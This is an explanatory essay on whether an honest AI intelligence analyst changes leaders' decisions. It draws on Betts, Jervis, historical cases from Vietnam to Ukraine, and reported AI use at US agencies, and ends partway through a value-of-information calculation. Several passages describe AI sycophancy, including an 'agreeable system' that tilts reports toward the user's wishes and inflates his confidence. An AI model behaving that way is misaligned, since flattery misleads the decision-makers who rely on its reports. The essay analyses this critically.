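# Whether a truthful AI intelligence analyst matters when leaders can ignore it or replace it

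## Intelligence analysis, the leaders it serves and the AI analyst

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgments that a government's leaders can use in making decisions. AI systems now do parts of this work, which raises the question of how much it matters whether they are honest.

Suppose a prime minister wants to bomb a factory abroad because he believes it makes nerve agent. His intelligence agency uses an AI system to analyse satellite images, intercepted calls and customs records, and the system correctly reports that the evidence does not support his belief and that the factory probably makes pesticide. The prime minister can still ignore the report and order the strike. He can also ask another AI system the same question and see whether he prefers its answer. If he then bombs the factory, the first system's honesty has made no difference to the people inside.

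The political scientist Richard Betts argued in the 1970s that intelligence fails more often because leaders reject sound analysis than because analysts produce bad analysis. Robert Jervis later traced much of the friction between leaders and analysts to the different demands of their jobs. If they are right, a truthful AI analyst would address the less common cause of intelligence failure.

### From collection to decision

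Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers hand over the work of gathering and interpreting information to a service that can go where they cannot. For example, a minister cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so the service recruits someone with access to them. The producer is the agency, analyst or AI system that makes the assessment, and the consumer is the leader or official who receives it and decides what to do.

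*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) is an essay by a former CIA analyst who briefed the vice president and was later a director on the National Security Council, the president's coordinating staff. Curlee openly criticizes the Trump administration, and her essay is an argument as well as a description. In her account, collectors first bring in raw reporting, such as an intercepted call or a stolen document, with notes on how far to trust the source. Analysts then weigh this reporting and combine it with what the government already knows. They explain what is happening and judge what is likely to come next. Their drafts go through review. In the United States, the most consequential judgments end up in the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary for the president and a few senior officials.

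The path often starts with a question from the consumer's side. In January 2025, Curlee passed one to the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the 18 US intelligence agencies. The White House wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The council concluded that Venezuela's government had not, which undercut the administration's case in court.

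Not every question gets such a joint answer. Officials told Reuters that the CIA had stopped co-authoring key assessments with the council in 2025, according to RadarOnline's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026), a second-hand account of the Reuters investigation. The CIA disputes this and says it participates fully. The dispute matters for an AI analyst because its reports would compete with others, and somebody chooses which ones the leader sees.

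An estimate is a formal intelligence judgment about something uncertain, usually with a stated level of confidence. In "The factory probably makes pesticide; moderate confidence", "probably" describes how likely the claim is to be true, and "moderate confidence" describes the evidence, which may be thin, old or dependent on one source. A leader who hears only "pesticide" doesn't learn how likely the claim is or how good the evidence is.

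The analyst advises and the leader decides, for two reasons. The first is that an estimate answers only part of the leader's question. What the factory makes is a matter of evidence, but whether to bomb it also depends on allies, the law, how many people live nearby and how much risk the leader will accept. A prime minister who acts on a one-in-five chance that the factory makes nerve agent may be reckless or prudent, even if he understood the estimate perfectly. The second reason is accountability, since voters can remove a prime minister for a bad war but not an analyst. Counting the reports that leaders set aside would therefore overstate the number of bad decisions.

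Intelligence officers have argued for more than 70 years about how closely analysts should work with decision-makers. Sherman Kent, who founded modern American analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance to protect their objectivity. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, warned that leaders will not read analysis that ignores the questions in front of them. According to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, Kent also defined intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action and thought analysis was useless if it arrived late or had no bearing on a decision. An AI analyst faces the same tension, because a system that reports honestly on a question nobody is asking has no more effect than one that nobody consults.

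### Neglect and politicization

Neglect occurs when a leader ignores an assessment or uses only the parts that suit his existing views. Politicization occurs when pressure, or the anticipation of it, changes the content of the assessment itself to favour a preferred policy.

The factory example shows the difference between neglect and politicization. The prime minister neglects the estimate if it reaches him as "probably pesticide" and he orders the strike without reading it, or reads it but quotes in parliament only the sentence that admits some doubt. The head of the agency politicizes the estimate if he knows what the prime minister hopes to hear and changes "probably pesticide" to "nerve agent cannot be excluded" before sending it, even if nobody told him to. The new wording is not false, which is partly why politicization is hard to prove.

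Curlee separates several forms of politicization. In direct manipulation, someone demands a different conclusion, as when General William Westmoreland cut the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967 over a CIA analyst's objections. In indirect politicization, leaders give no order but make the desired answer plain through repeated requests, the questions they choose and the people they invite to meetings. She also counts cherry-picking, where officials bypass the analysis and promote reports that support the answer they want. Cherry-picking fits better under neglect, because officials leave the assessment unaltered and the fault lies in how they use it.

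An AI system has no career to protect and no boss to fear, so a truthful one would remove some of the politicization that comes from analysts anticipating what their superiors want to hear. But leaders could still ignore its analysis, and people could still alter it before it reached them. Curlee recalls a general in Baghdad in 2005 who sat down at her laptop an hour before a call with the president and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising.

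### Truthful, accurate and under control

A truthful AI analyst reports what the evidence supports and how uncertain its conclusions are, regardless of what the leaders it serves want to hear.

A report is accurate if it matches the world. A truthful system can still produce inaccurate reports, because its evidence can be wrong. Before the Iraq war of 2003, a source code-named "Curveball" supplied fabricated reporting on Iraqi weapons. A system that took in such reports without any sign of the fabrication could describe the evidence faithfully and still mislead its reader. An adversary who knows which data the system reads can also plant false material. Conversely, a system that always tells the prime minister what he wants to hear will be accurate whenever he happens to be right. One correct report is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness. Many reports provide better evidence, especially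 those in which the facts conflicted with the consumer's wishes.

Even the most scrupulous AI analyst can be controlled by the leaders it serves. It runs on someone's servers, and whoever holds the contract can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. Human analysts are also exposed to such control, though the United States has given them some protection. After the failures over the attacks of September 2001 and over Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 to make analysis objective, timely and based on all available sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the current rulebook for analysts, provides for dissent channels and footnoted alternative views, and the same reforms created an ombudsman who hears complaints of politicization. The CIA (2026) says analysis must be "independent of political consideration". Such a rule governs what analysts write but does not oblige a leader to read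 it or to keep the analyst.

Sycophancy, as AI researchers use the term, is a system's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants. An agreeable system is one whose reports lean towards the consumer's preferred conclusion, whether through sycophancy or because someone set it up that way. Its reports can look exactly like the product of indirect politicization, and the wording of a question can prompt both. Curlee notes that the White House's question about Tren de Aragua matched, nearly word for word, the condition for invoking the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. Experienced officials could recognize what was at stake in that phrasing and answer against it. A sycophantic system might tilt its answer because of the phrasing alone, and the person asking might not notice that he had influenced it.

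### What AI does in the agencies in late 2026

The clearest case of AI output reaching leaders comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency was already circulating products labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The label tells commanders, the defense secretary and the president that no person touched the product. It also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed a human's interpretation. Whitworth added that a human may still need to check the model's work in targeting and warning.

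The public record on the CIA is thinner. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Accounts conflict on whether humans were involved in writing that report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, while SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the organization that hosted Ellis's speech, calls it "AI-assisted". Ellis's remarks, as Defense One reported them, do not settle which is right.

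Other tools in use sort and summarize information. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses language models to summarize large volumes of public material and lets analysts ask it questions through a chatbot. It also describes software at the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, which helps analysts find the relevant intercepts among millions. SCSP reports that technical teams have brought the Defense Intelligence Agency's ChatDIA tool to the US military command for the Indo-Pacific. The Cipher Brief piece adds, without citing a source, that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. This claim follows a passage on imagery, so it may well refer to the NGA's labelled products.

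Much of the rest is still planned. Ellis promised analysts AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, though he said that they "won't do the thinking". The CIA aims to build them into all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. They will also test conclusions, according to the Cipher Brief piece, and Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The NGA says in an undated notice that it is preparing to roll out generative AI. In May 2026 its new director announced a forthcoming plan for an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) relays press reports, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA is due to begin a reorganization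 in October 2026 that includes a mission center for AI.

The factory case therefore goes further than anything these officials have described. They speak of machines that read, translate, draft and check, with an analyst between the machine and the leader. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, said that "only people can decide which path to follow." But the gap is narrowing. The Cipher Brief piece imagines an ambassador who questions an AI system directly in the half hour before a meeting, and says that elements of this exist today. According to SCSP, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, wants the opposite, with analysts free to experiment and policymakers shown no unrefined output. The choice matters for honesty because an ambassador who questions the machine alone can rephrase the question until the answer suits him.

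### Disregard, reconfiguration and supplier change

An honest report on the factory can lose its effect in three ways. The easiest for the prime minister is to ignore it, which requires no change to the system.

Officials can reconfigure the system while keeping the same supplier. They rewrite its instructions, retrain it or move it under a different office, and the next report on the factory is milder or goes to someone who will not pass it on. Some reconfiguration is ordinary maintenance, since a system that makes mistakes needs correction, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether a change was meant to fix errors or suppress unwelcome findings.

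Supplier change means replacing one company's AI system with another's. American policy already makes this easier, for reasons that have little to do with unwelcome estimates. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump called on the heads of the security departments and agencies to adopt a variety of AI providers quickly, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and to seek assurances that nobody will interrupt their access. He also directed them to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Pentagon had moved to drop the AI company Anthropic in March in a dispute over limits on military use. In April, Ellis said the CIA could not let "the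 whims of a single company" constrain it.

Using several suppliers is a sensible precaution against an outage, and a second system can catch the first one's errors. But the same contracts allow answer shopping, in which a leader consults several sources and relies on the one that agrees with him. The prime minister then doesn't need to cancel any of them. He can ask about the factory three times and take the reply that reports nerve agent to his cabinet.

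## Why leaders reject sound analysis

Leaders in many countries have ignored sound intelligence, for many reasons. Political scientists disagree about how much leaders are to blame for intelligence failures.

### Why better organization does not prevent failure

Much of this debate goes back to Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that governments cannot prevent intelligence failures by reorganizing their agencies, drawing on studies of surprise attacks from Pearl Harbor in 1941 to the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973.

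Betts first argues that the evidence is usually ambiguous. An analyst who sees tanks moving towards a border cannot be certain whether they are there for an invasion or an exercise. Betts repeated the story of a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said he had been wrong only twice. His forecasts were nearly always right, but they would have been no use in 1914 or 1939, when war came.

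Because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders can read their own beliefs into it. Betts cited research suggesting that uncertainty leads decision-makers to deny that their goals conflict, and even to see conflicting goals as supporting each other. He concluded that leaders' psychology was the main cause of the major failures to heed warnings of attack, judge how a military operation was going and plan for the long term. He thought analysts who overlooked relevant data were much less to blame.

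Analysis and decision also influence each other. Betts thought the two processes ran together rather than in sequence, so that intelligence failure was inseparable from policy failure. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis 2010) gives an example from the Nixon administration. CIA analysts had written pessimistic assessments of a planned American invasion of Cambodia. Richard Helms, the agency's director, did not forward them because he realized that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had made up their minds and would only be infuriated. The assessments turned out to be accurate.

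Betts then went through the usual remedies and found that leaders lacked the time for some and that others created new problems. One remedy is worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the most dangerous explanation and warn accordingly. But false alarms make later warnings less credible. In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought an attack was likely, but none came. When he was right in October, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who doubted that an attack was coming.

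Another remedy, multiple advocacy, has rival experts argue in front of the leader. Betts objected that giving every side an equal hearing strengthens mistaken arguments as well as correct ones, and that a leader who is not an expert has trouble judging between experts. Leaders also have little time to read. Betts was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, and even in that job he never managed to read all the analysis relevant to his work.

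New institutions did not solve the problem either. After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed six changes, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts matched each of them to something the United States already had, and the Americans had also failed to foresee the war.

Some failures call for opposite remedies. A Senate committee found that American leaders misjudged the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they followed the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. In October 1973, officials had made the reverse mistake, dismissing signs of war in raw reports because finished analysis understated the danger. A rule that leaders should trust finished analysis would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second.

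Nearly 30 years later, Betts restated his view in his book *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Dujmovic's review for the CIA's journal. The book divides the obstacles to good intelligence into foreign adversaries, the faults of bureaucracies and the limits of human thinking. Reform can change bureaucracies, but "cognition cannot be altered by legislation". Betts still thought some changes worthwhile. For example, he wanted each major estimate to include a generalist's argument that events might break with the past.

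### What leaders want from analysts

Jervis attributes the friction between leaders and analysts to their different jobs. A leader has to choose a policy, persuade others to support it and live with the consequences, so he needs confidence and a persuasive case. An analyst only has to work out what is happening, even if the answer makes the leader's choice harder.

Leaders dislike trade-offs, and Jervis thinks they often convince themselves that none exist. During the Cold War, supporters of a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests believed that the tests endangered public health. They also claimed that a ban would improve military security and that the United States could easily verify it, rather than arguing that saving lives was worth some loss of security. Opponents who feared that a ban would weaken security came to believe that the tests were harmless. The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations,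 which both favored a ban, were unhappy with analysis suggesting that verification would be difficult.

The case for invading Iraq in 2003 also combined claims that all favored war, though each could have been true without the others. The Bush administration held that Saddam Hussein was hard to deter, had weapons of mass destruction and had ties to terrorists. It expected the war to be cheap, reconstruction to be easy and a new Iraqi government to encourage democracy in the region. Vice President Dick Cheney had once recognized that removing Saddam could throw Iraq into chaos, but he stopped believing this as he became more convinced of the need for war.

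Analysts were not promoting a policy, so they did not need all of these claims to be true. They wrongly agreed that Iraq had weapons programs, but they were largely right to deny that Saddam was collaborating with al-Qaeda and to warn that Iraqis might resist after the invasion. The administration embraced the judgment about weapons, repeatedly pressed the analysts on al-Qaeda and ignored the warning about resistance, so the analysts' most accurate work had the least effect on the decision.

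Doubt can also damage a policy that is already under way. During the 1991 Gulf War, the CIA estimated that bombing had done much less damage than the air force reported. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, demanded that the agency stop making such estimates. He objected that its figures undermined his troops' confidence, but did not claim that they were wrong. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, similarly told a scholar who wanted presidents to hear conflicting advice that presidents needed confidence more than warnings.

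Jervis also says that analysis can have an effect only during a short period, after a leader starts paying attention to a problem and before he commits himself. A CIA official told him that the agency "could not give away intelligence on Iran before the crisis". Once the crisis began, senior officials quickly formed their own views.

Sound analysis can arrive too late to change a decision, as it did before Operation Market Garden, the Allied airborne attack towards Arnhem in 1944. Shortly before the attack, codebreakers discovered that the Germans had more and better-trained troops in the area than the Allies had expected. Jervis believes that commanders would never have approved the operation if they had known this earlier. But Eisenhower had already agreed to it, partly to conciliate the British general Bernard Montgomery, and reversing the decision would have been too damaging politically.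 A faster analyst, human or machine, would more often report before leaders commit themselves, but speed doesn't help after they have done so.

### Where Jervis differs from Betts

Betts and Jervis agree that some intelligence failures are unavoidable and that leaders often resist what analysts tell them. But the two cases at the center of Jervis's book are largely failures of analysis. Before the 1979 revolution, the CIA was slow to see that the shah of Iran might fall, and in 2002 American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had active weapons programs. Leaders did not reject a correct estimate in either case, because the agencies had not produced one.

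Jervis found serious errors in analysts' reasoning about Iraq. Analysts learned, for example, that Iraq was using intermediaries to buy aluminum tubes, and most took the secrecy as a sign that the tubes were for enriching uranium. But UN resolutions also barred Iraq from importing such material for conventional weapons, so it would have hidden the purchase either way. Analysts also paid too little attention to missing evidence, such as the lack of signs that Iraq was looking for the other parts a centrifuge needs.

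Correcting these errors would have made the analysts less certain without giving them the right answer. Jervis thinks the most reasonable conclusion in 2002 was that Iraq probably had active programs, though the evidence left much doubt. He doubts that any estimate faithful to the available information would have stopped the invasion. He also doubts that an earlier warning about Iran would have led to an effective policy, because the government was deeply divided and outsiders could do little about the forces driving the revolution.

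He allows one exception on Iraq. If agencies had recognized in the mid-1990s that Saddam had postponed or abandoned his weapons ambitions, Bush might have accepted that view on taking office, before he had moved far toward war.

Betts and Jervis therefore disagree about why leaders end up with the wrong answer. In Betts's typical case, someone in the government has the correct answer and the leader dismisses it. In Jervis's two cases, nobody who could advise the leader had it, and careful work on the same evidence probably wouldn't have produced it. Both accounts suggest that better analysis alone would change little. A leader who listened would make a large difference in Betts's cases but a much smaller one in Jervis's. In 2002, a perfectly truthful AI analyst working from the same reports as the humans would presumably have told Bush that Iraq probably had the weapons.

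### Why leaders can manage without analysts

Rovner (2008) points out in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* that leaders have no legal or procedural obligation to pay attention to intelligence. They come into office with firm views about the world and their own networks of informants and advisers. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Rovner writes that a leader may neglect intelligence because he thinks the analysis is shoddy, dislikes its conclusions or trusts his own sources and instincts more.

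Analysts can give leaders reason to ignore them. To protect their objectivity, some agencies stay so far from policymaking that they play no part in it. A reviewer of Betts's book in The American Interest (2007) recalled that intelligence products too often addressed questions no one was asking. Appearing politicized hurt analysts far more than being irrelevant did, so writing a safe but useless paper was a sensible career choice. Rovner worries that a leader who neglects intelligence loses both new information and a check on his own beliefs. He considers politicization even more damaging, especially when leaders press agencies to support commitments the leaders have already made in public.

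The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin attributes the rejection of sound analysis to how policy is made rather than to stubbornness or laziness. Leaders and their advisers assess a situation for themselves as part of making policy, so an agency's analysis repeats a step they have already taken. The analysis is redundant if it agrees with their assessment, and if it disagrees, they prefer their own. A foreign minister who has negotiated with a neighboring president for ten years will probably trust his own judgment of that president's intentions over an agency's report.

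Marrin's explanation works best for broad judgments of this kind. But the minister cannot count the neighbor's missile launchers himself, so a report that counts them does not duplicate his own analysis. Agreement can also be valuable, since two assessments that reach the same conclusion justify more confidence than one, provided they are independent. If an analyst has guessed what the minister thinks, agreeing with him adds nothing.

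### The domino theory, 1964

American presidents had warned that if South Vietnam fell to communism, the rest of Southeast Asia would follow like a row of dominoes. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson formally asked the CIA whether this would necessarily happen, according to HISTORY.com's *CIA report challenges "domino theory"* (2009). Sherman Kent replied that June in *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"?* (1964), writing for the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the agency's formal judgments.

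The board thought that no country in the region, except possibly Cambodia, was likely to fall to communism quickly. It expected any further spread to take time, during which circumstances might turn against the communists. American military power in the region rested on island bases from the Philippines to Japan, which the United States could still use.

The memorandum reached senior officials. William Bundy of the State Department wrote on June 15 that he had arranged to add it to the papers for a meeting that evening in Secretary of State Dean Rusk's conference room. We can't tell from his note who read it. Early in 1965 Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and committed American combat troops in the South.

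Jervis uses the episode to show that leaders may not welcome even good news. Johnson had used the domino theory to justify his policy to others, and probably to himself, so a forecast that the other countries would survive made the war harder to defend.

But the memorandum is weaker evidence of neglect than this account suggests. Kent's board also wrote that losing South Vietnam and Laos would be "profoundly damaging" to the American position in the Far East, because the United States had publicly committed itself to preventing that loss. The board expected that Thailand would almost certainly move towards neutrality and that Indonesia would be bolder in its efforts to crush Malaysia. A president could have accepted every judgment in the document and still decided to fight to protect American credibility.

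When South Vietnam fell in 1975, Laos and Cambodia also came under communist rule but the rest of the region did not, much as the board had predicted. That does not settle the matter either, because the United States had fought for a decade by then, and nobody can know what would have followed a defeat in 1964.

The stronger evidence against Johnson comes from the conduct of the war. According to Jervis, civilian agencies soon doubted that bombing would cut the enemy's supply lines or force the North's leaders to give in. They also gave higher estimates of enemy strength than Johnson wanted to hear. He complained that intelligence officers were like a cow he milked as a boy, which would swing its filthy tail through a full bucket of milk.

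Betts's notes show that the CIA also sometimes issued more hopeful assessments, and that the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, drew Johnson's attention to one of them in June 1965. This one example proves little about what else Johnson read, but it shows how officials can choose what to pass on when advice is mixed.

### The Arab-Israeli war of 1967

Johnson seems to have been more willing to listen in May 1967, as Egypt moved troops towards Israel. Israeli officials seeking American help gave Washington a pessimistic assessment of their prospects. The CIA disagreed and forecast that Israel would win quickly, even against several Arab states at once. By the usual account, this helped persuade Johnson that Israel could manage without American forces. War broke out in June, and Israel won in six days.

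Johnson heeded the forecast of an Israeli victory, which shows that leaders sometimes listen to analysts. The case is weaker evidence that analysis can move a leader against his wishes, because Johnson was already fighting a war in Vietnam and had good reason to welcome advice that kept him out of another. A correct forecast of an Israeli defeat would have been a harder test, because it would have given him a reason to intervene.

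### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine, 2022

American and British intelligence foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine months before it began in February 2022. The episode looks like a clear modern case of leaders ignoring an accurate warning. The Guardian reconstructed it from interviews with more than 100 intelligence, military, diplomatic and political insiders (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2026).

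NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*, which summarizes the Guardian's account, reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent memos warning Kyiv at the end of October 2021. In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told NATO's intelligence chiefs that a massive Russian invasion was a real possibility. Many officials in the room were skeptical. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said "it's not like we held back something" that would have changed their minds. Adevărul's *Războiul improbabil al lui Putin* reports his view that the allies were convinced an invasion made no sense.

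Germany and France also thought Russia was bluffing to put pressure on Ukraine, according to The Insider's *Западные спецслужбы убедились, что Путин собирается напасть на Украину, по радиоперехватам*, a Russian-language summary of the investigation. Polish intelligence judged that the Russian troops in Belarus were badly trained recruits, fit only for a diversion. Several governments brought up Iraq. One European foreign minister reminded US Secretary of State Antony Blinken that he had believed the Americans in 2003 and that it had ended badly. The evidence was much better in 2021 than in 2003, but allies who saw only part of it had some reason to discount the source.

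In much of Europe the fault lay with analysts as well as leaders. The Guardian blames European intelligence services for refusing to believe that a full-scale war was coming. A German chancellor who listened carefully to the country's foreign intelligence service would have been no better prepared. Its head, Bruno Kahl, flew to Kyiv on the evening before the attack and declined to join a night convoy evacuating German diplomats. Polish intelligence later had to take him out along roads full of refugees.

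Ukraine fits Betts's account more closely. According to Adevărul, an American intelligence official recalled that intelligence leaders had begun to grasp the danger in the final weeks, but the political leadership refused to accept it until the last moment. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the warnings in public because he feared an economic panic. That fear could justify calm speeches, but it is a weaker justification for refusing, until the end, to declare the martial law that his commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wanted so that he could start moving troops. Still, martial law would have frightened the public, and it was Zelensky's job to weigh the risk of panic against the risk of invasion.

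The same warnings had more effect in Washington and London. In an interview for Freedman and Freedman's *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami* (2026), Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of the armed forces, was asked how Britain came to commit itself to Ukraine so early. He began by crediting "extraordinary intelligence". Leaders there believed the warnings, but the invasion still went ahead. "We knew what he was up to," Jonathan Eyal of the RUSI think tank said of Putin in Reuters' *Putin launches a war the West saw coming* (2022). "The only problem was that we were not prepared to take the ultimate risk." Leaders who believe a warning may still decide that preventing the danger is too risky.

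Washington and London were also badly wrong about what would follow. They expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly and made plans to support a partisan war under a government in exile, according to The Insider. An ally that accepted their whole assessment would have been right about the invasion and wrong about Ukraine's chances of resisting it.

### When leaders are right to overrule analysts

Dujmovic notes that Betts warned against calling a judgment sound only because it proved accurate. In Jervis's account of Iraq, the soundest judgment available in 2002 was wrong about the weapons. A leader who had rejected that judgment on a hunch would have been right by luck.

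Leaders sometimes have good reasons to reject their analysts' judgment. Jervis argues that answers to broad questions, such as what another government intends, depend on general beliefs about politics as well as specific evidence. Analysts have such beliefs too, often without noticing, and a leader may reasonably prefer his own. In 1962 John McCone, the CIA's director, expected the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba, while his analysts did not. His evidence was no better than theirs, but he believed that the nuclear balance shaped world politics, so he thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a strong motive to improve his position. If McCone had been required to accept his analysts' view, he would have been wrong about the missiles. Jervis also thinks Ronald Reagan and his colleagues were probably right to suspect that liberal leanings had shaped analysts' view that the Soviet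 economy could withstand outside pressure.

A leader can even be right for bad reasons. In the spring of 1940 Winston Churchill persuaded his cabinet to reject peace talks with Germany by arguing that bombing and guerrilla warfare could break an overstretched German economy. Jervis calls this argument "a complete fantasy", yet few people now wish that Churchill had given up.

Such examples should make us cautious about any rule that forces leaders to follow their analysts. But the examples are also chosen in hindsight, because people remember the stubborn leaders who won. Stalin was just as stubborn in 1941, when he dismissed extensive evidence that Germany was about to attack.

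A leader has a stronger case for overruling an assessment on broad judgments than on specific facts. The prime minister may know more than his analysts about how his allies would react to a strike on the factory, but his general views about dictators are very little help in working out which chemicals it makes.

### How often leaders are at fault

Betts claims that failures occur more often among the leaders who use intelligence than among those who produce it, but nobody has the data to test this properly. Jervis writes that scholars cannot estimate how often intelligence fails, because it would be hard to count either the failures or the assessments. He adds that studying only failures makes it impossible to test what caused them, since the same factors may have been present when intelligence succeeded.

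Hindsight makes the problem worse. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts's work the idea that accurate signals are always in the system before a significant failure. If so, an investigator can always find a warning that somebody ignored, but that does not show that a reasonable leader should have picked it out from the false alarms.

Suppose an agency sends a minister 100 estimates, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and he rejects five of each. Half of his rejections are justified. He accepts 75 correct estimates and 15 mistaken ones, so analysts' mistakes mislead him three times as often as he wrongly rejects their work. A historian who collects ignored warnings will still conclude that he did not listen, because the collection will include the five correct estimates he rejected. No one knows the real numbers, and different ones could easily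 make wrongful rejection the more common problem.

Successes are especially hard to count. If a warning leads a government to prepare and the attacker calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. When a minister drops a bad idea because of an estimate, there may be no public record of it.

The historical record shows that leaders of different parties and countries have disregarded accurate assessments, sometimes on questions of war. They tend to do so above all when they have already committed to a policy. The record does not show what share of correct assessments leaders reject, or what share of failures they would avoid by listening. Betts and Jervis worked mainly from famous cases, which usually became famous because something went wrong. To estimate how often leaders reject sound analysis and how much difference it makes, researchers would need a representative sample of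 estimates, with a record of what the leader did about each one and what happened next.

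## When an honest report can change a decision: a worked calculation

A report can improve a decision only if something it might contain would make the leader act differently. If the prime minister will bomb the factory whatever his AI analyst reports, the report is worth nothing to that decision, however accurate it is. Decision theorists call the worth of a report its value of information. They calculate it before the report arrives by comparing how well the leader can expect to do with the report and without it.

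### What the report is worth to a leader who listens

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The prime minister is 60% sure that the factory makes nerve agent. He assigns 100 units of harm to bombing a pesticide plant, the same to leaving a nerve-agent plant standing, and zero to a correct choice. His AI analyst is truthful and is right 80% of the time, whichever product the factory makes.

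Without a report, he bombs, because nerve agent is more likely than not. He is wrong in 40 out of 100 such situations, so his average loss is 40. If he follows the analyst, he is wrong only when the analyst is, and his average loss is 20. The report reduces his average loss by 20.

Out of 100 such situations, the analyst's reports would fall out like this:

| | Factory makes nerve agent | Factory makes pesticide |
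|---|---|---|
| Analyst reports nerve agent | 48 | 8 |
| Analyst reports pesticide | 12 | 32 |

When the analyst reports nerve agent, the prime minister orders the strike, as he would have done without the report. All of the value comes from the bottom row, where the analyst reports pesticide and he calls off the strike. This prevents 32 mistaken strikes but also spares 12 real nerve-agent plants. A leader who reads every report but acts only on those that agree with him therefore gains nothing from them.

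Now suppose he follows half of the contrary reports, chosen at random. He prevents 16 mistaken strikes but also spares 6 real plants, so the analyst is worth 10.

The analyst's value depends heavily on which half of the contrary reports he heeds. If he is good at telling when the analyst is wrong, the 22 contrary reports he rejects will include all 12 mistaken ones, and the analyst is worth 22 to him, slightly more than if he had followed every report. If he rejects only correct reports, the analyst is worth minus 2, and he would have done better with no analyst.

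### When a rational leader ignores the report

Suppose instead that the prime minister is 90% sure. A contrary report lowers his confidence to 69%, and he still bombs. Given what he believes, he is right to do so, because the average loss is 10 if he acts on his own view and 20 if he obeys the analyst.

The calculation is easier in odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the factory makes nerve agent. The analyst is four times as likely to report pesticide when the factory makes pesticide (80%) as when it makes nerve agent (20%), so a report of pesticide divides the odds by four, to 9 to 4, or 69%. A leader who starts at 60% has odds of 3 to 2, and the same report lowers them to 3 to 8, or 27%.

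When both mistakes are equally bad, a contrary report changes the decision only if the leader's confidence is below the report's accuracy. The report's value is then 100 times the gap between the two. A report with 80% accuracy is worth 20 to a leader who is 60% sure, 10 to one who is 70% sure, and nothing to one who is 80% sure or more. Even a perfect report would be worth only 10 to the leader who is 90% sure, because he expects to be wrong only 10% of the time without it.

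If one mistake is worse than the other, the threshold changes. Suppose missing a nerve-agent plant does 300 units of harm and a mistaken strike still does 100. The prime minister should then bomb whenever he thinks nerve agent is more than 25% likely. A contrary report lowers his estimate from 60% to 27%, so he still bombs. An observer who sees him strike against his analyst's advice cannot tell from that alone whether he misjudged the evidence or feared nerve agent more than the observer does.

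This excuses the prime minister only if he has good grounds for his confidence. Suppose he is 90% sure but his evidence supports only 60%. He expects an average loss of 10 but actually faces 40, and he doesn't notice that ignoring the analyst has added 20 to his average loss. His reasoning about the report is sound, but he went wrong earlier, when he talked himself into being 90% sure. Jervis thinks leaders often do this once they have a policy to defend.

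An honest analyst can still influence some confident leaders by stating how strong the evidence is. Suppose half of the analyst's reports rest on strong evidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are right 65% of the time, so the average is still 80%. If the analyst doesn't label the reports, the leader who is 90% sure ignores them all. If the analyst labels them honestly, he follows the strong ones, and his average loss falls by 2.5, from 10 to 7.5. If the analyst claimed 95% for every report, he would follow the weak ones too, and his average loss would double from 10 to 20.

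### Adding an agreeable system

The leader who is 60% sure might also have a second AI system that always confirms what he already thinks. He doesn't know this and believes it is right 80% of the time, like the honest analyst. He asks it first. It reports nerve agent, which raises his odds from 3:2 to 6:1, or 86%. The honest analyst then reports pesticide, which brings him back to 60%, so he bombs.

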